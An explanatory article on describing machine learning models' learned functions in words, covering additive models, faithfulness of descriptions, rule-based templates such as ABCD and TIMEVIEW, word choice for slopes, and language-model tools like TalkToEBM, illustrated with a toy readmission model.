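# Explaining machine learning models by describing their learned functions in words

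## What does it mean to describe a learned function in words?

A trained machine learning model is a function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. For example, a hospital might use a model that takes in a patient's age, blood pressure and recent admissions and returns the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A training procedure adjusts the function until its outputs fit what happened in thousands of past cases. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the model computes after training. Describing it in words means writing ordinary sentences from which a reader can tell which features matter, in which direction, how much, and over what range.

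In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give an example of why someone would want to describe a learned function in words. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to choose outpatients would have put asthmatics in danger. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks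 had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which was less accurate but which they could read.

### Additive models

Some learned functions are much easier to put into words than others. Much of the difficulty comes from interactions, where one feature's effect on the output depends on another feature's value. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the example 2 + e^x1 − x2 + x1·x2. Because of the x1·x2 term, moving x1 from 0 to 1 adds about 1.7 to the output when x2 is 0 and about 4.7 when x2 is 3, so an accurate description of how much x1 changes the output has to mention x2.

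An additive model (in full, a generalized additive model, or GAM) excludes this by construction. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + … + fp(xp)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (the probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no outcome), and b is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns that feature's contribution, regardless of the other features. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where adding contributions makes sense. If every shape function is a straight line, the result is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

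Making a prediction takes only lookups and addition. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe each shape function as a lookup table: find the patient's age on the age curve, read off the contribution, do the same for every other feature, add everything up, and convert the total back to a probability. (Many additive models also admit a few terms that depend on two features at once. The later pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.)

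For yes-or-no outcomes, the scale is usually log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, 10% is about −2.2 and 90% is about +2.2. Log-odds can take any value, so adding contributions never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. However, log-odds are unfamiliar. Adding 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability. Going from −5 to −4 raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while going from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%.

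Shape functions come in two common forms, depending on the fitting method. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model released by Nori and colleagues, cycles through the features, adding a shallow decision tree for one feature at a time. Each tree splits the feature's range into intervals and assigns one number to each. A feature's shape function is the sum of its trees, so it is a step function, flat within each interval with jumps in between.

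In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) instead gave each feature its own small neural network and trained all the networks together. The curves were smooth when they used standard components, but jagged when they used one designed to let the output change sharply over a tiny change in input. The two versions were about equally accurate on a dataset of intensive-care patients, so how bumpy a curve looks depends partly on the method chosen to fit it.

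With either method, the curves and the baseline are the entire model, so Agarwal and colleagues are right to call the plotted curves "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". However, *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that much work on additive models tacitly assumes that anyone can understand a one-feature function by plotting it, even when the fitting method produces very complicated curves. It calls this assumption too strong in some cases. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue more broadly for caution in calling these models interpretable at all.

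### A toy readmission model

A made-up model with two features can show most of the ways a description in words can succeed or fail. It predicts the log-odds that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

- The baseline b is −2.2, which is a probability of about 10%.
- The age curve is 0 up to age 50, rises in a straight line to +1.2 at age 80, and stays at +1.2 after that. (The slope is 0.04 per year.)
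- The curve for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, is U-shaped. It is 0 at 120 and grows with the square of the distance from 120: a reading of 95 or 145 adds 0.25, and a reading of 70 or 170 adds 1.

For a patient aged 70 with a reading of 145, age contributes 0.8 and blood pressure 0.25, so the total is −2.2 + 0.8 + 0.25 = −1.15, which corresponds to a probability of 24%.

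In the toy model, the curves are zero for a patient aged 50 or younger with a reading of 120. Real software usually instead shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients and moves the difference into the baseline, which doesn't change the predictions.

Models trained on real patient data have learned curves similar to both of these. Caruana and colleagues trained a readmission model on 195,901 patients, with nearly 4,000 features for each. Age had little effect between 2 and 50, and the predicted risk then rose slowly to 80 and a little more after that. Even at its peak, age contributed only about +0.03, a fortieth of the toy's +1.2. They suggest, among other reasons, that thousands of more specific features already accounted for most of what age could have contributed. The intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues has a U-shaped curve for systolic pressure, with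 the lowest risk of death near 120 and higher risk on both sides. This U is less tidy than the toy's, with small breaks at 175, 200 and 225.

### Three descriptions of one curve

"Age raises the predicted risk of readmission in later life" is a true but vague description of the toy model's age curve. A reader learns from it the direction of the effect and very little else. The description fits a curve that rises gradually from age 65 and reaches +0.05 at 90, and it also fits one that jumps by 3 at age 75. For a 76-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 120, the first curve gives a probability of 10% and the second gives 69%, while the toy model gives 24%.

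An exact description of a learned curve might be "Age adds nothing up to 50. From 50 to 80 it adds 0.04 log-odds per year, reaching +1.2, and it stays at +1.2 for older patients." A reader can redraw the curve from this description and can also catch a typing error, since 30 years at 0.04 per year must total 1.2.

A false description would be "Every year of age after 20 adds 0.02 log-odds to the predicted risk." It is shorter than the exact description and sounds just as confident, but the complete curve a reader can rebuild from it is incorrect.

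| Age | Contribution in the toy model | Implied by the exact description | Implied by the false description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 65 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The vague description has no column because it gives no numbers. The false one happens to be right at age 80, so a reader who checked only that age would find no error. At 50 it is off by 0.6, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 17%. Faithfulness is agreement between what a description implies about the model and what the model computes, and a precise description can lack it.

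Real descriptions mostly fall between these examples. Caruana and colleagues describe their pneumonia age curve as low and constant from 18 to 50, rising slowly to 66, rising quickly to 90, and level after that. Most readers could sketch something useful from this sentence. Yet on the same page they say there is no evidence of risk increasing above 85, which is five years before the rise ends in their other description, even though they built the model and had the plot in front of them. The sentence also leaves out two small jumps, at 67 and 86, and an apparent dip after 100, which they discuss separately and which may be noise.

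### The whole function and the single prediction

All three sentences above describe the age curve over its whole range. Many explanations are narrower and cover only why a particular patient got a particular score. Surveys such as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) call the first kind global and the second local.

For the patient of 70 with a reading of 145, a local explanation might run: "The predicted risk is 24%. Age added 0.8 and blood pressure added 0.25." Every word is faithful, and it fixes exactly one point on each curve. Nobody could learn from it that age stops mattering after 80, or that a reading of 95 would have added just as much as 145 did. In an additive model the traffic runs one way: someone who has the whole curves can work out any patient's explanation by arithmetic, while someone who has one patient's explanation cannot recover the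 curves. (For models with no curves to read off, people fall back on attributions, which are numbers crediting each feature with part of one prediction, or on surrogates, simpler models that imitate the original.)

Local explanations are useful when a model is too large to describe in full. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, so they presented three patients, with the six largest contributions for each. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, all six terms were drugs, several of them for chemotherapy, and together they added a little over 1.5 log-odds. The paper describes this as tripling the odds, but the factor is closer to four and a half. This error suggests how hard log-odds are to read, even for specialists.

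### What the model computes and why

"In this model, having asthma lowers the predicted risk of death" describes a computation, and anyone with the model's curves can check it. "Because asthmatics got faster and more intensive care" gives a reason, which is a claim about hospitals in the years when the data were collected. Inspecting the model can't confirm that claim; the 1990s researchers knew it from other sources. Caruana and colleagues state plainly that their models are not causal, and that working out the causes behind a curve is a job for human experts.

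In practice, the two kinds of statement appear together. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, the pneumonia curve for creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) and asked what was surprising about it. GPT-4 first said that predicted risk falls above a level of about 5.0 and again after about 10.4. It then suggested that there may have been too few patients with such high levels for the model to learn the right pattern, or that such patients may have received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the whole response accurate and potentially useful. That rating is some evidence that the suggested reasons were sensible, but only the description of the curve can be checked against the model itself.

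Faithfulness concerns only whether a description matches the model, so a description can be faithful to a bad model. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) worked with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They obtained faithful descriptions even of formulas that fitted their data poorly. They consider this desirable, which seems right, because someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know its flaws.

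### Faithful, short, understood

Mayrhuber and colleagues also set three requirements for a good description. A human must be able to understand it, it must translate back into a formula whose output stays within a set distance of the model's, and it should be no more complex than necessary. Any one of these is easy to meet alone. "Age raises risk" is short and clear, but too vague to translate back into such a formula. A printout of every step of every curve is faithful, but the text version of the pneumonia model in Bordt and colleagues' study came to 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), more than GPT-4 could process at once.

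The same conflict has reached the courts. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The judgment, published by BAILII, records that the firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation was short and easy to follow, but an Austrian court held that it did not let her understand how her score came about. The information she received also indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal. An expert appointed by a second court wanted the firm to disclose the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data are assigned the same value.

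According to the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way the customer can understand. Merely providing an algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

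This is awkward even in the toy model, which has only two features. Most people do not think in log-odds, so a writer might translate the exact description into probabilities: "Being over 80 rather than under 50 raises the predicted risk from 10% to 27%." That is much easier to understand, but it is correct only for patients with a blood pressure of 120. For patients with a reading of 194, the same age difference raises the predicted risk from 50% to 77%. The writer can add the blood pressure, which makes the sentence longer, or go back to log-odds, which fewer readers will understand.

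## How can fixed rules turn a fitted curve into sentences?

Software can write something like the exact description of the toy age curve without a language model. A programmer decides in advance which shapes the software should recognize and which phrase goes with each. The software then measures the curve and fills in the numbers. The same curve always yields the same sentence, and anyone who doubts a phrase can look up the rule behind it. But the software only has phrases for the shapes the programmer thought of. When a curve fits none of them, the programmer can write more rules or restrict the model to curves the existing rules cover.

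### Building a model from describable parts

In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) restricted which models could be fitted. Their system, Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery (ABCD), takes a time series such as monthly passenger numbers, searches for a model that fits it, and writes a report with plots and text. They present it as the beginnings of an "automatic statistician".

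ABCD's models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. Some curves start out more probable than others, and the data then shift the probability towards curves that pass near the observed points. The starting probabilities come from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the curve's heights at inputs x and x′. For any finite set of inputs, the heights follow a joint normal distribution with these covariances and, in ABCD, mean zero.

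The squared exponential kernel, for example, is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² sets how far the curve moves from zero, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly it can change. In one part of a model of solar activity, ABCD fitted a length-scale of 23.1 years. At that value, the correlation between the curve's heights is 0.91 for points 10 years apart and 0.10 for points 50 years apart. So the curve changes little within a decade but can change a lot over a century.

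ABCD has five base kernels, and each comes with a phrase.

| Kernel | Curves it makes probable | As a noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise (WN) | unrelated values at every point | uncorrelated noise | |
| Constant (C) | level lines | constant | |
| Linear (LIN) | straight lines | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Squared exponential (SE) | smooth curves | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
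| Periodic (PER) | exactly repeating curves | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |

These kernels can be added or multiplied to build richer models. Adding two kernels gives the kernel for the sum of two independent curves, so SE + LIN describes a smooth curve plus a straight trend. Multiplying makes one kernel modify the other. A PER curve repeats exactly, but in SE × PER the correlation between distant cycles weakens, so the repeating shape can change gradually. Multiplying by LIN makes the curve's swings grow or shrink steadily.

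A third operation, the changepoint, switches from one kernel to another at some date. Its formula is CP(k1, k2) = k1 × σ + k2 × σ̄, where σ is now a factor close to 1 before the date and close to 0 after it, and σ̄ is the reverse. Lloyd and colleagues found changepoints essential for realistic time series.

The search for a good combination is greedy, which means that it keeps only the best candidate at each step. ABCD starts from white noise alone. It generates variants by adding a base kernel, multiplying by one, swapping one for another or inserting a changepoint, and tunes the numerical parameters of each variant. It then keeps the variant with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and repeats the process from there, ten levels deep. The criterion is

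BIC = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n

where p(D | M) is the probability of the data under the model, |M| is the number of kernel parameters and n is the number of data points. The second term penalizes complexity. With 400 yearly readings, log n is about 6, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it makes the data at least 20 times as probable. This keeps the descriptions from growing without limit, since every additional kernel means more text.

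### From a kernel to sentences

The search often ends with a nested expression that no phrase in the table fits. Lloyd and colleagues work through this one:

SE × (WN × LIN + CP(C, PER))

The first step is to write out the changepoint and multiply everything through, as in school algebra:

SE × WN × LIN + SE × C × σ + SE × PER × σ̄

Some products then simplify. White noise has zero covariance between any two different points, and zero times anything is still zero, so SE × WN is just white noise again. Multiplying by a constant changes only the size of a kernel, so SE × C is just SE. That leaves

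WN × LIN + SE × σ + SE × PER × σ̄

Because a sum of kernels means a sum of curves, each of the three terms can have its own sentence. Within a term, one kernel supplies the noun and the others become modifiers. A fixed ranking picks the noun: PER always wins if it is present, then come WN, SE and C, then LIN, and the changepoint factors come last. In the third term PER therefore supplies the noun, and SE turns into the word "approximately". With made-up dates and lengths filled in, the output would be:

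- Uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing amplitude.
- A smooth function with a lengthscale of 20 years, which applies until 1950.
- An approximately periodic function with a period of 11 years, which applies from 1950.

ABCD also has a rule for ordering the sentences. At each step it adds the component that most reduces prediction error on held-out stretches of the data.

### The solar and airline reports

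Lloyd and colleagues ran ABCD on yearly figures for solar irradiance (the power of sunlight reaching Earth) from 1610 to 2011. These data have two well-known features. There is a cycle of roughly 11 years, and there is a quiet period from 1645 to 1715, the Maunder minimum, when sunspots were extremely rare. ABCD found eight components, and the first four account for 92.3% of the variation:

1. A constant.
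2. A constant that applies only from 1643 until 1716.
3. A smooth function that applies outside those years.
4. An approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years, again outside those years.

Nobody had given the system information about the sunspot cycle or the Maunder minimum, but it dated the minimum's start and end to within two years. Lloyd and colleagues also gave the same data to Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas. Its formula, a constant plus a product of two sine waves, missed both features.

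The report on the airline data, monthly passenger numbers from around 1949 to 1960, is simpler. A linearly increasing function accounts for 85.4% of the variation. Adding a yearly cycle whose swings grow linearly brings the total to 98.5%. The remaining components are a smooth function and noise that grows over time.

These summaries are impressive, but most describe a kernel, which stands for a family of curves, rather than the particular curve that ABCD fitted. The second solar sentence leaves out that the constant is negative, so a reader can't tell whether the sun was dimmer or brighter between 1643 and 1716. The component described in the third sentence accounts for 35% of the variation, but "a smooth function" could describe a curve that rises for three centuries or one that falls. Readers have to get the direction from the plot beside the text, whereas even the vague description of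 the toy age curve gave one.

Lloyd and colleagues also changed the model to make it easier to describe. An earlier version of the method had used the rational quadratic kernel, which is equivalent to a mixture of infinitely many squared exponentials with different length-scales. A single rational quadratic component could contain both a slow trend and rapid wiggles, and no short phrase describes both. They removed this kernel and left out another common one, the Matérn, for similar reasons. Without the rational quadratic, ABCD split what had been one such component of the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record into a medium-term trend and short-term deviations.

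They also subtracted hidden constants from the linear and periodic kernels. Otherwise, a product of the two would expand as (PER + C) × (LIN + C) = C + PER + LIN + PER × LIN, and describing it would take four sentences instead of one.

These changes barely reduce accuracy, because the remaining kernels can express nearly the same models. The researchers also tried a stricter version, which was less accurate. BIC can give a nested expression a small penalty even when it multiplies out into many components, so this version multiplies everything out during the search, which penalizes long descriptions more heavily. The researchers tested both versions on 13 time series by fitting the first 90% of each and predicting the rest. The original version's median error was 1.07 times that of the best method for each series, and the more describable version's was 1.45 times.

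It is unknown whether readers understand the reports better as a result. Lloyd and colleagues used their own "best judgement" to set the details of the phrasing, measured only predictive accuracy, and reported no test with readers.

### Describing the curve piece by piece

A description of the fitted curve itself needs different building blocks. Kacprzyk, Liu and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Transparent Time Series Forecasting*, start from psychological research suggesting that people read a line graph as trends, high and low points and reversals rather than as a list of values. (*Visual Stenography* (2025) points the same way: people redrawing noisy line charts kept the trends, peaks and valleys but drew the noise only loosely.)

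Kacprzyk and colleagues cut a curve into the smallest number of pieces where each piece has one shape from a fixed list. They call the shapes motifs, the sequence of motifs the curve's composition, and the places where pieces meet transition points. Their main list has seven motifs, which differ in the sign of the slope (whether the curve is rising or falling) and the sign of the curvature (whether the slope is increasing or decreasing).

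| Slope | Curvature | In words | Where it occurs in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | stays level | age, up to 50 and after 80 |
| positive | zero | rises in a straight line | age, from 50 to 80 |
| negative | zero | falls in a straight line | |
| positive | positive | rises faster and faster | blood pressure above 120 |
| positive | negative | rises more and more slowly | |
| negative | positive | falls more and more slowly | blood pressure below 120 |
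| negative | negative | falls faster and faster | |

When the curve is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots, the software can find the pieces with calculus. Between two knots, the slope is a quadratic function and the curvature is a linear one, so simple formulas give the places where either changes sign. The software then labels each piece and merges neighbors that have the same label.

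A composition has no numbers in it, so *No Equations Needed* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the semantic representation of a curve as the composition together with a set of numbers that make it precise. These include the coordinates of the transition points, the slope at the start, and the slope and curvature at the last transition point. If the last piece goes on forever, the set also includes numbers suited to its shape, such as the level that the curve approaches.

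Both papers mostly use time as the horizontal axis, but the method works just as well with age or blood pressure. The toy age curve has the composition "level, straight rise, level" and transition points at (50, 0) and (80, 1.2). From these, a program with a simple template can produce the exact description again: "Level at 0 up to age 50, then a straight rise to +1.2 at age 80, then level." Because every piece is straight, the composition and the two points determine the whole curve.

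The blood-pressure curve is harder to describe precisely. Between 70 and 170, the template produces "Falls more and more slowly from +1 at 70 to 0 at 120, then rises faster and faster to +1 at 170." This is also correct, but many curves fit it. At a reading of 95, the true contribution is 0.25, while the sentence fits any value between 0 and 0.5. For a patient aged 50 or younger, that range corresponds to a predicted risk of 10% to 15%. Whether this matters depends on the tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between described and actual output. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the template can add another point, such as "+0.25 at 95", but this makes the sentence longer.

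A more serious weakness is that the motifs depend only on signs, not on size. If the age curve dipped by 0.001 at 63 and then recovered, the composition would gain a falling piece, just as it would for a dip of 1. Step functions are even worse, because each step of an explainable boosting machine's curve is a separate level piece, so a curve with 200 steps would need a description with 200 parts. Before applying the method to such a curve, someone has to smooth it or decide which changes are too small to mention.

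Like Lloyd and colleagues, Kacprzyk and colleagues avoid most of this by choosing a model that suits the description. Their forecasting model, TIMEVIEW, predicts a curve from fixed facts about a case, such as how a tumor's volume will change over time given the patient's characteristics and the drug dose. It can only produce cubic splines with a limited number of knots. Reducing the number of knots reduces the number of possible pieces but makes the curve fit the data less closely.

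The TIMEVIEW paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy minor. On each of four real datasets, TIMEVIEW's mean squared error was somewhat higher than the best black-box model's. The gap was small for blood levels of the transplant drug tacrolimus (0.31 against 0.29) and larger for airfoil noise (0.13 against 0.09).

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's 2025 system produces the description before the curve. One part of the model predicts the composition and its numbers, and a second part constructs a curve that matches them. The description can't misstate the shape of the curve, because the model builds the curve from the description. Users can also change the model by editing the description.

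One of their examples is logistic growth, in which a population approaches a maximum, here 2.8. A population that starts below 1.4 grows faster and faster, then more and more slowly. One that starts between 1.4 and 2.8 grows more and more slowly from the start, and one that starts above 2.8 shrinks towards it. A population of exactly 2.8 should stay level, but they approximate that case with a curve that still rises slightly, so even here the available shapes limit what the model can compute. *Skip the Equations* (Kacprzyk, Piskorz and van der Schaar, 2025) extended the approach to several quantities at once and to curves that depend on a patient's characteristics.

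### Templates for models that already exist

Often the model is already in use, and nobody wants to retrain it just to describe it. Templates suit an additive model in this case because its curves and contributions can be measured without retraining.

Hohman, Srinivasan and Drucker (2019) built a prototype of this kind, *TeleGam*, which displays an additive model's curves and contributions next to generated sentences. Hohman (2020) documents the rules in *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*. The main example is a model that predicts house prices.

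For a single house, TeleGam names each feature whose contribution is more than 15% of the predicted price. To compare two houses, it rescales all predictions and contributions to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. It treats two predictions as similar if they are less than 0.25 apart and as very different if they are more than 0.75 apart. It counts a feature towards the difference if its contributions to the two predictions are more than 0.25 apart.

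To describe the model as a whole, TeleGam sorts the features into four groups by the shape of their curves: rising lines, falling lines, non-linear and flat. A clustering algorithm formed the groups, and the researchers inspected and named them. The toy blood-pressure curve would presumably count as non-linear, which is true but doesn't distinguish a U from a wave or a step. This matters less in TeleGam than it would on paper, because pointing at the sentence brings up the plots.

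Users can also choose how much detail they want, which is a neat way to handle the conflict between brevity and completeness. In the example Hohman and colleagues showed at the 2019 launch, the short version of a comparison attributes the difference between two predictions to "some features", the middle version to "9 features", and the long version adds both predicted prices and the fact that 9 features are 25% of the total. Even the long version doesn't name the nine features or give the size of their effects. All three versions also attribute the difference only "potentially" to these features, which is odd for an additive model, because the difference between two scores is exactly the sum of the differences in contributions.

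The 15% rule shows how easily a fixed threshold can fail outside the case it was designed for. It divides each contribution by the total prediction, which makes sense for house prices because they are always positive, although even there the rule, taken literally, leaves out every feature that lowers the price. In the toy readmission model, the patient aged 70 with a reading of 145 has a total of −1.15 log-odds, to which age contributes +0.8. The ratio is −0.7, which is below 0.15, so the rule would leave out the most important feature. Hohman chose the thresholds by trying out values, and illustrates the system with an imaginary data scientist at a real-estate firm rather than a user study.

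### Borrowing rules from doctors

*From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025) bases its templates on how doctors and patients talk. Swedish spine clinics use a tool that predicts how a patient would fare after surgery, including the probability that pain will be gone or much better after a year. It uses generalized linear models, which are additive models whose curves are straight lines. The existing tool gives no reasons for an individual patient's prediction.

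The researchers searched 220 transcribed Norwegian consultations for the word "why" and read through a Swedish textbook on doctor–patient conversation. This gave them only four dialogues, with 88 utterances in total. They labeled each part of an argument using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. In "You have a cold, since you have a runny nose", "you have a cold" is the claim and "you have a runny nose" is the datum, a fact about this patient. The warrant is the general rule that connects them, that a runny nose is a symptom of a cold.

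Speakers supported a claim with at most three facts and rarely stated the warrant, the reason a fact supports the claim. They worded the fact so that the listener could guess it. One doctor who wanted a lung X-ray described the patient's oxygen level as "a bit lower than one would expect", which implies that low oxygen may be a sign of lung disease.

The templates follow the same pattern. The screen shows up to three factors in the patient's favor and up to three against, and the user can ask for more. Each numerical factor has a phrase, such as "Relatively mild back pain", that compares the patient with the average patient who has the same diagnosis. General rules appear only if the user asks for more information. One is "The less back pain, the higher the calculated probability of a successful outcome", followed by a note that the difference can be up to 13 percentage points.

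Berman and colleagues prove that a reader who guesses the general rule from the phrase will guess correctly. Suppose the screen lists "Relatively mild back pain" as a favorable factor. The phrase appears only when the patient's pain score X is above zero but below the average X̄, so X − X̄ is negative. The factor counts as favorable only when β(X − X̄) is positive, where β is the model's coefficient for back pain, so β must be negative. In this model, then, less pain always goes with a better predicted outcome.

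The proof requires a line that is straight, or at least never changes direction. If the average reading on the toy blood-pressure curve is 130, a patient with a reading of 95 gets a higher contribution than the average patient (0.25 against 0.04), so the template would list "Relatively low blood pressure" as a factor that raises the risk. The reader would naturally conclude that higher readings are safer, but a reading of 170 adds 1. The template is therefore safe only for curves that never both rise and fall. A composition in the style of Kacprzyk and colleagues would show this reversal because it contains both a falling and a rising piece.

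The "up to" figures partly solve the problem of putting log-odds into probabilities. In logistic regression, a change of 1 in log-odds changes the probability by at most 25 percentage points, because the conversion from log-odds to probability has a maximum slope of 1/4. In the toy model, age contributes at most 1.2, so its effect can't exceed 30 points, whatever the patient's blood pressure. This limit is an overestimate for most patients. With a blood pressure reading of 120, for example, the largest possible difference is 17 points. The researchers made a similar compromise in the chart beside the text, which adds up contributions as if they were probabilities, and they acknowledge that this is not completely faithful.

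They also adjusted the models to make them easier to explain in words. "Treated at a university clinic" is a poor explanation because it leaves open whether a public or a private clinic would have been better, whereas "relatively mild" has an obvious opposite. So for answers on a short scale, such as walking distance, they treated the answer as a number rather than as separate categories whenever accuracy stayed within a set margin. The finished models were only moderately accurate. Given one patient who was satisfied after surgery and one who was not, the models gave the satisfied patient the higher score 65–69% of the time.

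Four people tried an early prototype, three in a workshop and one alone. One workshop participant was an orthopedic surgeon and co-author who had not helped build it. The testers seemed to read the phrases as intended, and asked for positive wording ("the younger … the higher" in place of "the older … the lower"). The surgeon asked whether the relation between age and satisfaction is really "a curve rather than linear". This is the workshop's most encouraging result, because the surgeon had learned from the text that the model uses a straight line and could object on medical grounds. But a test with four people, one of them an author, can't show that most surgeons would notice this, and no patients took part.

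### How steep is "sharp"?

Templates also need words for how large a change is. A program can check "rises" against the sign of the slope, but it needs a threshold to check "rises sharply". For the description to be faithful, readers must share that threshold.

In *What Is the Difference Between a Mountain and a Molehill?*, Bromley and Setlur (2023) tried to measure how people use such words. They showed 16 line charts to 67 people from a data analytics company's mailing list. Each chart had seven straight segments with slopes between −3 and +3. Participants dragged words from a list of 42 onto the parts of the charts that the words described, which produced 1,892 labels.

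Averaging the slopes that people described with each word puts the words on a scale. The verbs range from "tanking", for the steepest downward slopes, through "slumping" and "growing", to "soaring", for the steepest upward ones. Modifiers change the meaning a great deal. "Taking off" had an average slope of 0.7 where people also used "gradual", and 2.7 where they also used "quick".

Bromley and Setlur turned these averages into a rule for captions. The software approximates a curve by straight lines and measures the slope of each. It then finds the adjective–verb pairs whose average slope is within 0.5 of the measured one and picks the pair that people most often used together, so that the caption has "fast tanking" rather than "stagnant accelerating". This margin is as large as the gentle slopes in the charts, so the rule can't reliably distinguish a gentle rise from a level line.

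The measurements also have a flaw, which Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) point out in *SlopeSeeker*. A person who put "soaring" on a chart with seven segments may have had more than one of them in mind. So the researchers repeated the measurement with isolated arrows. Eighty people saw 41 words one at a time and clicked every arrow that suited the word, out of 13 ranging from straight down to straight up. They gave 5,346 labels in total.

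On average, the words again fell into a sensible order, from "tanking" to "booming". But individuals disagreed widely: participants matched each of the 13 arrow positions with at least 16 different words, and one with 29. A template's designer can therefore rely on readers to know that "soaring" is steeper than "growing", but not to work out a slope from either word. Participants in both studies were on mailing lists at analytics software companies, and other readers may agree less.

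Even if everyone agreed on how to describe arrows, learned functions would still pose a problem, because the angle of a plotted curve depends on the plot's scale. The toy age curve looks steep on a plot whose vertical axis stops at 1.2 and almost flat on one that runs to 10. The age curve in Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has a fortieth of the effect, but it could look just as steep on a plot scaled to fit it. A program that picks words by angle could write "rises sharply" for both. A description such as "rises by 0.04 log-odds per year" doesn't depend on the axis.

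## How do language models describe the curves of an additive model?

Unlike a template, a language model can write a sentence about a curve of any shape, and it can skip steps too small to matter without anyone setting a threshold. However, no rule determines its wording, so someone has to check the sentence against the curve.

Bordt and colleagues released an open-source tool for this, TalkToEBM, which passes the curves of an explainable boosting machine to a language model as text. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had already tried the method on the pneumonia data in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. Both papers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but most of the difficulties they describe don't depend on which language model is used.

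### Turning a curve into text

The curve of an explainable boosting machine is a step function, so a list of intervals with one number each can reproduce it exactly. TalkToEBM writes this list in JSON, a common text format for data. The toy age curve rises in a straight line, which a boosting machine would approximate with steps. If each step covers five years and takes the line's value at the middle of the interval, the text is:

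```
Feature Name: Age
Feature Type: continuous
Means: {"(18.0, 50.0)": 0.0, "(50.0, 55.0)": 0.1,
        "(55.0, 60.0)": 0.3, "(60.0, 65.0)": 0.5,
        "(65.0, 70.0)": 0.7, "(70.0, 75.0)": 0.9,
        "(75.0, 80.0)": 1.1, "(80.0, 100.0)": 1.2}
```

For a real model, TalkToEBM adds two more lists, with the lower and upper ends of a 95% confidence interval for each step.

Real curves are much more irregular than this one. Bordt and colleagues show the age curve from a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It has 31 intervals and 14 turning points (places where it changes from rising to falling or the reverse). A rule-based description would need a level piece for each interval. A person might say that the model raises the predicted chance of survival for children between about 3 and 17 and lowers it for people in their mid-forties or over 53. Ideally, a language model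 would write something like the person's description.

The conversation follows a fixed script. A standing instruction casts the language model as an expert statistician, explains the format, and tells it to draw on the curve, the description of the dataset and its own knowledge of the world. The user then describes the dataset, supplies one curve and makes three requests in turn:

1. Describe the general pattern.
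2. Point out anything surprising, and suggest what may have caused it.
3. Summarize the feature's influence in at most seven sentences.

### From single curves to the whole model

TalkToEBM repeats this conversation for every feature. It then gives the language model all the summaries, along with each feature's overall importance score, and prompts it to describe the whole additive model.

In 2023 this division was a necessity, because the whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4, at 43,592 tokens, while the longest single curve needed only 2,345. Later models accept much longer inputs, but additivity is still what makes the division legitimate: a correct description of one curve stays correct whatever the other curves look like. (A black-box model has no separate curves to list, although a language model can work from its SHAP values instead.)

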